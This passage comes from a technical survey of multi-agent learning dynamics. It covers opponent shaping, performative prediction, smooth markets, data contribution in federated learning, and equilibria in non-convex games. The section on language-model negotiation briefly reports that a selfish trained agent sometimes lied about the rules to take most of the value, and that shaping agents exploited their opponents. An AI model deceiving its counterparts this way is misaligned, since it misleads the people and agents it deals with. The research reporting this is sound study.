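The first two terms alone give the LookAhead rule, under which agent 1 does not try to steer agent 2. The last term is the shaping term, in which ∂₁₂ℓ₂ measures how x₁ changes agent 2's gradient and ∂₂ℓ₁ measures how agent 2's movement affects agent 1's loss.

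In the game with a = b = ½, suppose that only learner 1 uses LOLA. Play then settles at x₁ = 2/(3 − η), which is above 2/3, so learner 1 gains by pushing x₂ down. With η = 1 it reaches x₁ = 1, the value to which it would do best to commit in advance. But if both learners use LOLA, each tries to push the other down, and they settle at

x₁ = x₂ = (1 − ½η)/(1.5 − η)

This is further from the social optimum than the original equilibrium. With η = 0.2, both learners play 0.692, and the social cost rises from 0.556 to 0.574.

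Stable Opponent Shaping, which Letcher and colleagues propose, multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks when shaping would turn the update too far away from LookAhead's direction, and also when the joint gradient F is close to zero. With small enough steps, they prove that the method:

- converges from nearby to any point where F = 0, J is invertible and the symmetric part of J has no negative eigenvalue
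- converges only to points where F = 0
- almost never converges to a strict saddle, where J has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, if it starts at a random point.

In a convex game without constraints, those points are the Nash equilibria. Stable Opponent Shaping can therefore influence which equilibrium the agents reach, but it cannot improve the outcome when the game has only one equilibrium. With a = b = ½, it can settle only at (2/3, 2/3), where the social cost is still 0.556.

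Gemp and colleagues give a game in which neither method helps:

ℓ₁ = x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ) and ℓ₂ = x₂² + 1/(x₁² + κ)

Both variables are in [0, 1], and κ is between 0 and 1. Each agent's best choice is 0 whatever the other does, so both have a loss of 1/κ at equilibrium. The social optimum is at x₁ = x₂ = √(1 − κ), where each loss is 2 − κ. With κ = 0.1, the losses are 10 at equilibrium and 1.9 at the optimum. Because neither agent's gradient depends on the other's variable, both extra terms in LOLA are zero, and the agents follow plain gradient descent to the worse outcome. The same is true of the ten-player prisoner's dilemma above.

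Full loss sharing makes the optimum an equilibrium here, but each agent's mixed loss is no longer convex. Its slope is also zero at 0, so agents that start exactly there would not move. A subsidy of 2√(1 − κ) per unit, about 1.9 when κ = 0.1, moves the unique equilibrium to the optimum and keeps the game convex.

### Shaping in repeated games

Shaping can achieve more when agents can respond to each other's past behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simple strategy lists the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. This game has many equilibria. In experiments by Letcher and colleagues, agents using LOLA or Stable Opponent Shaping mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Their average loss was close to 1. Agents using gradient descent or LookAhead mostly defected,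 and mutual defection gives a loss of 2.

LOLA needs the opponent's gradients and accounts for only one of the opponent's learning steps. Later methods learn by trial and error how their behaviour affects an opponent over many updates. Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. One copy, the opponent, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, was given a count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes.

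| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

These are average payoffs per round. In the stag hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate, shaping helped both of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping doubled the total payoff, but the shaper got nearly all of it. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation above its other payoffs, the shaper led its opponent to cooperate as well, and the opponent earned 2.86.

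*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) compares selfish training, full reward sharing and shaping in a negotiation game. Two agents divide coins that are worth 10 each to one agent and 1 each to the other. Neither agent knows at first which value it has, but they can exchange messages about their private information before proposing a split. The table shows average payoffs per round for agents built on Qwen2.5-7B.

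| First agent's training | Second agent's training | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Shaping | Shaping | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Shaping | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on summed rewards did almost as well as possible together, but selfish agents exploited them. The shaping method, Advantage Alignment, trains an agent to favour actions that help the other agent when its own recent results are better than expected, and actions that hurt the other agent when its results are worse. When Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against a fixed agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the selfish agent learned to cooperate. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on a low reasoning setting, a selfish agent learned to take most of the value, sometimes by lying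 about the rules. Advantage Alignment needs information about the other agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards. In two of eight training runs the agents still became greedy, and with another model, Olmo 3, training broke down.

Agents can also learn to shape each other without an explicit model of how others learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it. An opponent could then extort it by rewarding it for cooperating while taking more than an equal share. When two agents tried to extort each other, both became more cooperative. Without the varied opponents,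 or when agents were told whom they were playing, they ended up defecting.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) trained a neural network to produce the update rule itself. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own payoffs and what it observes in play. Against an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the rule eventually got the learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When the agent instead used its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the effect depended on how the policy changed over time, not only on the final policy. Two copies of the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. The rule had the best average score in a tournament of five games, but in the most complex game, a version of Coins, it had learned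 only ordinary policy-gradient updates and did not shape its opponents.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to steer opponents' beliefs instead of their parameters. It reports gains in controlled games with mixed motives, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the method is sensitive to errors in its value estimates and to the size of its gradients.

### Whether agents would take part

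A shaper does not need its opponent's consent, but loss sharing and charges usually require some form of agreement. With a = 3 and b = −3, full sharing leads to the social optimum, where learner 2's loss falls from 0.42 to −3 but learner 1's rises from 0.48 to 3. Learner 1 would therefore not agree to this without compensation.

Partial sharing can be acceptable to both learners without payments. At w = 0.35, learner 1's loss is 0.32 and learner 2's is 0.34. But increasing w gradually could be a problem, because at w = 0.2 learner 2's loss is 0.44, slightly more than without sharing.

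To reach the full optimum, learner 2 would have to pay learner 1 more than 2.52 but less than 3.42. Under the corrective charges, learner 2 pays 3 and learner 1 receives 3 at (1, 1), so the budget balances and each has a total loss of zero. In other games, the charges may produce a surplus or a deficit.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, when it is uncertain which of them values it more. It shows that no mechanism can ensure they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more, if both must be willing to take part and to report their values honestly, and no outsider adds money. Gemp and colleagues cite the theorem as proof of a broader claim than it supports, that no mechanism can at once be efficient, balance its budget, attract voluntary participants and make the desired behaviour an equilibrium.

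The theorem does not rule out the payment of 3, because both learners' losses are known. A similar difficulty arises if each learner's gain or loss is private. Learner 1 could then claim to need more than 2.52, and learner 2 could claim to gain less than 3.42, so they might fail to agree even though both could benefit.

D3C guarantees only a balanced budget and is designed to meet the other goals approximately. Agents start out almost entirely selfish and change their shares only when their losses rise, and an optional penalty discourages them from giving away too much of their own loss. Gemp and colleagues also cite the better individual results in their experiments as a reason to join, but those results came mainly from symmetric games, where agents gain about equally from cooperation. In the game with a = 3 and b = −3, the total loss is lowest at a point where learner 1 is much worse off,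 and D3C has no separate payments to compensate that learner.

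## Machine-learning systems that fit the model

How far these results apply to a real system depends on what its learners choose and how their losses respond to those choices. One can check the assumptions fairly directly for predictors that change their own training data, learners that gain only at each other's expense, and groups that train a model together.

### Predictors trained on data that react to them

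Traffic forecasts change the routes that drivers take, and so change the traffic. Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the data they are meant to predict. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, study several predictors that influence each other's data. Predictor i chooses parameters xᵢ, and its data z come from a distribution Dᵢ(x) that depends on everyone's parameters. Its loss is

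ℓᵢ(x) = E[hᵢ(xᵢ, z)], with z drawn from Dᵢ(x)

where hᵢ is the loss on one data point. Colleges that screen applicants fit this description, since applicants tailor their applications to several colleges at once. So do ride-share platforms that set prices from forecasts of demand, because customers compare prices.

The gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to xᵢ is Pᵢ + Qᵢ, where Pᵢ is the effect of changing the parameters while the data distribution stays the same, and Qᵢ is the effect of the resulting change in the data. At a Nash equilibrium in the interior of the strategy sets, Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0 for every predictor. At a performatively stable point, Pᵢ = 0 for every predictor, so each model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce. Teams that regularly retrain on fresh data can settle only at performatively stable points, because they cannot tell from a data set how different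 parameters would have changed it.

### A pricing example

Suppose two platforms each choose a price xᵢ, measured from some nominal price. Average demand is

zᵢ = 1 − αxᵢ + γxⱼ

and each platform minimises −zᵢxᵢ + ½xᵢ², which is minus its revenue plus a penalty for straying from the nominal price. If demand were fixed, the best price would be xᵢ = zᵢ. Retraining therefore sets each price to the latest average demand, and the stable price is 1/(1 + α − γ). At the Nash equilibrium, each platform also takes into account the customers it loses by raising its price, which gives 1/(1 + 2α − γ). The social optimum is 1/(1 + 2α − 2γ).

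| | Price (α = 0.3, γ = 0.1) | Gain per platform | Price (α = γ = 0.2) | Gain per platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.833 | 0.347 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.667 | 0.356 | 0.833 | 0.486 |
| Social optimum | 0.714 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, retraining from a price of 0 gives prices of 1, 0.8, 0.84 and 0.832, and soon settles at 0.833. This is too high, because the platforms ignore the customers they lose. But with α = γ = 0.2, retraining leads to the social optimum. The platforms still ignore both the customers they lose and those a higher price sends to their rival, but here the two errors cancel. Both platforms would earn less if they understood their own influence on demand. Narang and colleagues leave open which kind of equilibrium is more efficient in general.

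### When retraining converges

Three numbers determine whether retraining is sure to converge. For fixed data, the game among the predictors must be strongly monotone with some constant μ. Predictor i's gradient may change at a rate of at most βᵢ as the data change, and its data distribution may shift at a rate of at most sᵢ as the joint strategy changes. The shift is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move data points to turn one distribution into the other. Let

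ρ = √((β₁s₁/μ)² + … + (βₙsₙ/μ)²)

If ρ < 1, there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. The proof uses the earlier bound on how far the equilibrium of a strongly monotone game moves when the losses change.

The game itself is strongly monotone, with constant (1 − 2ρ)μ, under two stronger conditions. The first is that ρ < ½. The second is that fixing the parameters inside each hᵢ at any values, so that x changes only the distributions, gives a monotone game.

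In the pricing example, βᵢ and μ are 1 and ρ is √(2α² + 2γ²), which is 0.447 for the first pair of values and 0.4 for the second. The condition on the data holds because revenue is linear in demand and demand is linear in price. For the first pair, the theorem guarantees a constant of 0.11, while the true constant is 1.5. Still, the limit of ½ on ρ cannot be raised in general. For a single platform with α = −½, whose customers are attracted by a higher price, ρ is ½ and the loss simplifies to −x, which has no curvature. If α is any lower, the loss is not convex, even though it would be convex for any fixed level of demand.

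### Experiments on ride-share pricing

Narang and colleagues tested a larger version of the pricing game using data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Two simulated platforms adjusted their prices around a nominal $10 at 11 locations. The researchers took base demand from the data but assumed that raising a price by 50% lowers demand by 75%.

Total gains were about 90% of the social optimum at the Nash equilibrium and 83% at the stable point. The paper reports these figures as prices of anarchy of 0.899 and 0.829, which are below 1 because the losses are negative revenues.

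When one platform ignored every reaction to prices, its rival earned more than at the Nash equilibrium. When a platform considered its own effect on demand but ignored its rival's, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium.

To reach a Nash equilibrium, a platform must estimate how it influences its own data. If demand reacts linearly, it can do this with small random price changes. In the experiments, platforms that learned their influence this way converged almost as fast as platforms that knew it from the start, and both converged faster than platforms that used only their observed losses.

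### Instability in networks and crowds

The constant ρ does not account for which predictors influence which others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) replaces it with a matrix Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ is an upper bound on how far a unit change by predictor j can move predictor i's retrained model. If the spectral radius of Γ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, retraining converges geometrically to a unique stable point. Suppose nine predictors form a ring, and each moves the next one's retrained model by half of its own change. The spectral radius is 0.5, so retraining converges, but ρ is 1.5, so the earlier theorem does not apply.

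When the spectral radius r is above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which every learning rule based on local information has an excess loss that grows linearly for on the order of 1/(r − 1) rounds. This is a worst case, and some systems with r above 1 are easy to stabilise. In the pricing example with α = 0.9 and γ = 0.3, r is 1.2, and any difference between the two prices changes sign and grows by 20% in each round of retraining. If the platforms move only halfway to the retrained price each time, the prices converge.

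Many small predictors can also destabilise a system together. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study agents that use linear models to predict the same outcome. The outcome moves against each agent's forecast in proportion to that agent's influence. The game has a convex potential, and its only stable point also minimises the total loss. The agents use exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies weights instead of adding to them. Under mild conditions, play converges if the learning rates are small enough. But in a version with two features, for any fixed learning rate, play becomes chaotic once the agents' combined influence is large enough.

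In the simulation, the stable weight on one feature is 0.7. Play is chaotic with L = 14 and a learning rate η of 0.05, even when the agents see only noisy gradients. Near the stable point, each update multiplies the error by about 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). With η = 0.05, nearby play therefore moves away from the stable point once L exceeds about 8.5, so at most eight agents with an influence of 1 each could settle there.

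### Data that jump

The assumption most likely to fail is that data react smoothly and weakly, because decisions often depend on a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low, and the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recalls a case in which a cutoff removes every stable point. One predictor chooses θ between 0 and 1 and has squared loss. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The predictor's true loss is the larger of θ² and (1 − θ)², which is convex and has its minimum at ½, so an equilibrium exists there even though retraining on the latest data never reaches it.

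Farina and Perdomo show that low regret is enough for stability if predictors may randomise. Suppose a predictor uses any deterministic learning rule with low regret for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random. In expectation, no fixed model would have beaten the chosen one by more than the regret divided by T on the data those models generated. This bound shrinks as 1/√T for convex losses, and almost as fast as 1/T for squared or logistic loss. The result holds however the data react to the models, and it extends to several predictors. By contrast, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard when the data react strongly, even if they react smoothly.

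In the example with the cutoff, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest brings the predictions to ½. But a stable mixture is not necessarily a good choice, because stability depends only on how models perform on the data the mixture produces. A different model could produce different data and have a lower loss on them.

Accurate predictions can also be bad for the people they describe. Suppose people contribute to a common project only if a forecast puts participation above half. Forecasts that everyone will contribute and that nobody will are then both accurate, but people may be much better off with the first. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) finds such conflicts between accuracy and welfare in networks of people who react to predictions. It also concludes that strong enough reactions can produce several outcomes in which the predictions are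 accurate but welfare differs, so whoever makes the predictions partly chooses the outcome.

### Smooth markets

Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, study games in which one agent's gain from an interaction is always the other's loss. In terms of losses, a smooth market has the form

ℓᵢ(x) = fᵢ(xᵢ) + the sum over other agents j of gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with gᵢⱼ + gⱼᵢ = 0

The two-learner example has this form when b = −a. Several training schemes have it too:

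- GANs in which the two networks have exactly opposite losses.
- Adversarial training, in which one adversary per training example alters that example to raise a central model's loss.
- Self-play in a population, as in the StarCraft system AlphaStar, where one agent's win is another's defeat.
- Training on generated tasks, if the task generators earn rewards for difficulty.

The interaction terms cancel in the symmetric part of the Jacobian, as they do in the networks of zero-sum games described earlier, so a smooth market is monotone whenever it is convex.

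This makes learning robust to differences in speed. Suppose agent i moves continuously against its gradient Fᵢ at its own rate ηᵢ, and let V = ½(η₁‖F₁‖² + … + ηₙ‖Fₙ‖²). If Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓᵢ in xᵢ, then V changes at the rate

−(η₁²F₁ᵀH₁F₁ + … + ηₙ²FₙᵀHₙFₙ)

If every Hᵢ is positive definite, V falls until all the gradients are zero, whatever the learners' rates. Balduzzi and colleagues contrast this with "half a game", where ℓ₁ = ½εx₁² − x₁x₂ and ℓ₂ = ½εx₂² for a small ε. Learner 2's loss depends only on x₂, so x₂ goes to 0, and x₁ should follow. But learner 1's best response is x₂/ε, which magnifies small errors in x₂. In simulations with slight gradient noise, reducing learner 2's rate to an eighth prevented learner 1 from staying near the equilibrium. Adding x₁x₂ to learner 2's loss turns the game into a smooth market, and the same change in rates then had almost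 no effect.

These results are for continuous time. With a = 3 and b = −3, the two-learner example is a smooth market, but gradient descent fails to converge with steps of 0.2 or more, as shown earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, even without convexity, continuous play stays bounded if each agent's loss curves upwards once its parameters are large enough.

Smooth markets leave out interactions that help or harm both sides, such as congestion or useful shared data. Even ordinary trade does not quite fit, since buyers usually value what they buy more than the money they pay. The interactions cancel when the agents' costs are added, so the social cost is f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), and competition can only move agents away from its minimum. But in training, designers usually care about a by-product of the competition, such as realistic images or strong players, which the social cost does not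 measure.

Convexity is the assumption most likely to fail, and it can fail even for linear classifiers. When a linear classifier trains with logistic loss, the loss is convex in the classifier's weights and also convex in an adversary's changes to an example. The adversary maximises this loss, so its own loss is the negative, which is concave in those changes.

### How much data to contribute

In federated learning, participants train a joint model without pooling their raw data. Each may prefer to let the others supply the data. Suppose participant i contributes mᵢ examples at a cost of cᵢ each, and everyone receives a model whose error E(M) depends on the total, M. Participant i's loss is

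ℓᵢ = cᵢmᵢ + E(M)

If each additional unit of data reduces the error by less than the one before, E is convex, and so is each player's loss. The joint model can be a neural network, because each player chooses an amount of data, not the network's weights. The game has a convex potential, c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ + E(M), and is therefore monotone. The social cost differs from this potential because it includes E(M) n times instead of once.

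*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) proves that, at equilibrium, only the participant with the lowest cost of collecting data contributes, and it contributes exactly as much as it would have collected alone. The paper calls this catastrophic free-riding. The participant stops when another example would cost more than it would save, and at that point participants with higher costs have no reason to add any.

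Let E(M) = 1/M, and suppose four participants have costs of about 0.0001 per example, one of them slightly lower than the rest. At equilibrium, the participant with the lowest cost contributes 100 examples and the total loss is 0.05. The social optimum is 200 examples, with a total loss of 0.04. With n participants, the price of anarchy in this example is about (n + 1)/(2√n), which is 5/4 for four participants and about 5 for a hundred.

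Less extreme models also produce free-riding. *Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning* (2022) simulates a group of 20 in which 16 participants contribute nothing. *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) gives an example with four participants in which one contributes nothing because two others already provide the information it needs.

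*Collaboration in Participant-Centric Federated Learning* proposes excluding anyone who contributes less than a minimum. In the four-participant case, a minimum of 50 examples makes the social optimum an equilibrium. Each participant then has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.02 if it trained alone. However, a participant's loss now jumps at the minimum contribution, so it is no longer convex, and the general existence theorem does not apply.

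*Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) proves that an equilibrium exists if accuracy has diminishing returns, each participant's share of the profit is concave in its contribution, and privacy costs are convex. Its experiments on CIFAR-10 images showed diminishing returns in accuracy. This assumption is the most likely to fail when participants need different data or a minimum amount of it. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers participants with different data distributions who contribute whole numbers of examples. If more data never hurts anyone, an equilibrium exists when participants can randomise, but one case with three participants has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

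A minimum requirement can also leave a group stuck in a bad equilibrium. In *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* (2013), people decide how precisely to report their data for a joint linear model, and they lose some privacy by reporting. If too few people report anything, nobody can estimate the model, and one more person's data may not be enough to change that. Staying silent is then an equilibrium with infinite social cost, so the price of anarchy is infinite. The game has only one equilibrium apart from these trivial ones.

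### How far to personalise a model

Participants can also keep separate models and pull them towards each other. Liu, Li and Zhu (2020), in *Distributed Machine Learning with Strategic Network Design*, give participant i a loss of the form

ℓᵢ = hᵢ(xᵢ) + the sum over other participants j of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is now the loss on the participant's own data. If every hᵢ is convex and the weights are fixed, the game is convex. If the weights are also mutual (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), it has a convex potential and is monotone. When hᵢ is the squared distance from the participant's own ideal model, this is the opinion game of Bindel and colleagues, so the total loss at equilibrium is at most 9/8 of the optimum.

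Liu and colleagues also let participants divide a fixed total weight among the others. Each participant then favours the models closest to its own, so groups with similar data can form around different models. They show that this gives a lower total loss than standard distributed learning over a fixed network. Each participant's loss is convex in its parameters and in its weights separately, but not in both together, because it multiplies each weight by a squared distance. The algorithm therefore alternates between updating the parameters and updating the weights, and it provably converges when the weights are mutual.

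In practice, influence often goes one way. A hospital with few patients may gain by keeping its model close to a large hospital's, but the large hospital has little reason to do the same. Neither the potential nor the 9/8 bound applies in such cases.

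## What remains when the losses are not convex

A neural network's loss is usually convex in its outputs but not in its weights. For example, if a network with two weights outputs their product, w₁w₂, and the target output is 1, the squared-error loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is a parabola in the output. In the weights, it is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0), so it is not convex.

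If learners choose weights, a pure Nash equilibrium may not exist, as an earlier example showed. The regret of gradient descent can also grow in proportion to T. The regret proof relied on convexity, which ensures that the slope at the current strategy limits what any other strategy could gain. In the example above, both slopes are zero at (0, 0), so a learner that starts there never moves and adds ½ to its regret in every round.

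Some results do not need convexity. Low regret still leads to coarse correlated equilibrium, and (λ, μ)-smoothness still bounds the average social cost of agents with low regret. But low regret is much harder to achieve without convexity. With a single agent, a coarse correlated equilibrium puts all its probability on global minima, and finding a global minimum is NP-hard in general. The eigenvalue test for convergence also still applies, but only to play that starts close to a point where the joint gradient is zero.

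### Stationary points and local equilibria

A stationary point of the joint gradient is a joint strategy x⋆ with ⟨F(x⋆), x − x⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every x. If the strategy sets are compact and convex and F is continuous, such a point exists, because a projected gradient step is a continuous map and so has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. A local Nash equilibrium meets the stricter condition that, for some δ > 0, no agent can lower its loss by moving a distance of at most δ. In a convex game, both notions are equivalent to Nash equilibrium.

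Without convexity, gradient descent can settle at a stationary point that is not even a local equilibrium. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, gives a Jacobian that leads to a simple example. Let both variables lie in [−1, 1], with losses

ℓ₁ = −x₁² + 4x₁x₂ and ℓ₂ = 2x₂² − 4x₁x₂

The joint gradient is zero at the origin, and the eigenvalues of J are 1 ± √7·i. Their real parts are positive, so gradient descent converges to the origin from nearby for any step size below ¼. Yet when x₂ = 0, agent 1's loss is −x₁², so x₁ = 0 is its worst possible choice. Play converges because agent 2 follows agent 1. If x₁ rises above zero, x₂ rises towards it, and the term 4x₁x₂ then pushes x₁ back down. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium because, as in the earlier non-convex example, agent 2 minimizes its loss by matching agent 1, while agent 1 can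 lower its loss by moving away.

*On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate local equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by moving at most δ. If each agent's gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the agent moves, every stationary point is such an equilibrium with ε = ½Lδ². The origin in the example reaches this bound exactly, because L is 2 for agent 1, which gains δ² by moving a distance δ.

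The table summarises what they report about non-convex games with compact strategy sets and smooth losses.

| Notion | Always exists | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash equilibrium | No | NP-hard |
| Mixed Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium | Yes | NP-hard |
| Strict local Nash equilibrium | No | NP-hard |
| Local equilibrium with ε of order δ² | Yes | PPAD-hard |
| Correlated equilibrium against finitely many rules | Yes | Efficient to approximate |
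| Correlated equilibrium against certain small changes | Yes | Efficient with ε of order δ² |

### No method converges in every game

If a single loss grows without limit in every direction, gradient descent with small enough steps converges to a point where the gradient is zero, under mild conditions. Letcher proves that no comparable guarantee is possible with two losses. The theorem covers every algorithm that meets two modest requirements:

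- It comes to rest only where the joint gradient is zero.
- From a random starting point, it almost never converges to a strict maximum, meaning a stationary point where the symmetric part of J is negative definite. At such a point, every agent could lower its loss by making any small move alone.

Letcher constructs a two-player game in which both losses grow without limit, but the only stationary point is a strict maximum. Any algorithm that meets the requirements must therefore either keep moving forever or drive both losses to infinity. The game is a smooth market, so making every interaction zero-sum does not guarantee convergence.

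A simpler game from the same paper shows how play can get trapped. It is zero-sum, with ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁ and

ℓ₁ = x₁x₂ − ½x₁² + ½x₂² + ¼x₁⁴ − ¼x₂⁴

If both agents move continuously against their gradients, half the squared distance to the origin changes at the rate

x₁² + x₂² − x₁⁴ − x₂⁴

This is positive when the distance is between 0 and 1, and negative when it is more than √2. Play therefore ends up in the ring between these distances from any starting point except the origin. The ring contains no stationary point, so the agents circle in it forever. Letcher proves that, with small enough steps, extragradient, the optimistic method, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping also stay bounded without converging in this game from almost every starting point.

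An algorithm of this kind can also fail when the game has a good stationary point. For any bounded, continuous distribution of starting points and any ε > 0, there is a game whose only stationary point is a strict minimum, where the symmetric part of J is positive definite, but the algorithm reaches it with probability at most ε. Letcher builds this game by changing the first game only inside a tiny disc around the origin.

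These games also show that such algorithms have no general measure of progress, because if a continuous score fell at every step, bounded play would have to approach a resting point. But Letcher designed the games to cause this failure. It is not yet known whether the large games that arise in practice, such as those between the two networks of a GAN, produce similar cycles.

### Correlated equilibria against small changes

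Even if play never settles, one can ask whether the agents would have gained by consistently making small changes to what they played. Ahunbay describes such changes with vector fields. A field f assigns a direction of movement to every joint strategy. A distribution is a first-order correlated equilibrium for a set of fields if, for every f in the set,

E⟨F(x), f(x)⟩ ≥ 0

after removing any part of f that would take an agent outside its strategy set. The inner product adds up the effects of the agents' moves on their own losses, so it describes a single agent's incentive only if f moves that agent alone. The equilibrium is coarse if every field is the gradient of some function h.

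Gradient descent approximates the coarse version even when the losses are not convex, because the total change in h still limits the agents' average gain. With discrete steps proportional to 1/√t, the error after T steps is about 1/√T times a factor that depends on h. Ahunbay proves this for strategy sets such as balls, boxes and simplices, and for every h with a Lipschitz gradient, even if play is chaotic. All the agents must use the same step sizes; otherwise, the guarantee covers only functions of the strategies of agents that share a step size.

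In the zero-sum game above, a single field is enough to bound the average distance of play from the origin. With both variables restricted to [−2, 2], the field f(x) = −x moves both agents slightly towards zero. For this field, the equilibrium condition requires the average of x₁² + x₂² to be at least the average of x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. Since x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is never less than ½(x₁² + x₂²)², the average squared distance from the origin is at most 2. Ahunbay shows that bounds on average outcomes generally come from functions of this kind, which generalise the Lyapunov functions used to prove convergence. But the condition does not exclude bad stationary points. The origin is a strict maximum, yet a distribution that always selects it satisfies the condition for every field, because F is zero there.

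Cai and colleagues give explicit bounds for changes of at most δ. In one family of rules, an agent adds the same short vector to whatever it played and projects back onto its strategy set. In another, it moves a small fixed fraction of the way towards one chosen strategy. Over a distance δ, a loss differs from its tangent by at most ½Lδ², so regret bounds for convex losses carry over with this additional error. For the rules that add a short vector, gradient descent has an average regret of at most

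2G√(δ(δ + D)/T) + ½Lδ²

where G bounds the gradients and D is the diameter of the strategy set. No move of length δ can gain more than Gδ anyway, so the bound is informative only if δ is well below 2G/L and T is large enough.

If an agent may change each strategy in any way by up to δ, no efficient algorithm can reduce the error from order δ² to any higher power of δ, such as δ^2.1, unless P = NP. This is true even with a single agent.

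Larger changes are manageable if the set of rules is finite. In the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, each agent uses Hedge to choose a probability distribution over the rules. It then starts from any strategy, applies about √T rules drawn from that distribution one after another, and plays a randomly chosen strategy from the resulting chain. Applying one more random rule shifts the chain by one place, so it changes the expected loss by at most about 1/√T if losses lie between 0 and 1. With N rules, the agent's regret is of order √(T·log N), and the agent never has to compute a fixed point.

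### Hidden convexity

Stronger guarantees are possible if the losses are convex in the networks' outputs and the agents can control those outputs well enough. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium*, study games where agent i chooses parameters θᵢ, a known smooth map χᵢ turns them into outputs xᵢ = χᵢ(θᵢ), and the loss depends only on everyone's outputs:

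ℓᵢ(θ) = fᵢ(χ₁(θ₁), …, χₙ(θₙ))

They assume that:

- the game in the outputs, with losses fᵢ, is monotone and has an equilibrium
- each agent can get arbitrarily close to every output in a closed convex set
- the Jacobian Dᵢ of χᵢ has singular values between two fixed positive numbers, so an agent can always move its outputs in any direction by adjusting its parameters slightly.

The network with output w₁w₂ fails the last condition at (0, 0), where no small change in the weights affects the output to first order. That is why gradient descent could get stuck there. The condition also requires each agent to have at least as many parameters as outputs.

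Plain gradient descent distorts the movement of the outputs, because the same change in the parameters can have a large effect in one place and a small effect in another. Preconditioned hidden gradient descent corrects for this:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η(DᵢᵀDᵢ)⁺∇ᵢℓᵢ

where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. By the chain rule, ∇ᵢℓᵢ = Dᵢᵀgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of fᵢ in agent i's own outputs. To first order, the outputs therefore change by

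−ηDᵢ(DᵢᵀDᵢ)⁺Dᵢᵀgᵢ = −ηgᵢ

This is an ordinary gradient step in the monotone game, although the agents adjust only their parameters.

For example, suppose one agent outputs x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a sigmoid, and has the loss ½(x − ½)². At θ = −2, the output is 0.119 and its derivative is 0.105. A plain gradient step on θ with η = 0.1 raises the output by only 0.0004. The preconditioned step raises it by 0.044, close to the 0.038 of a gradient step taken directly on the output. But the derivative of a sigmoid approaches zero at both ends, so it has no positive lower bound. At θ = −8, the preconditioned step would move θ to about 141, where the output is almost exactly 1 and further changes in θ barely affect it.

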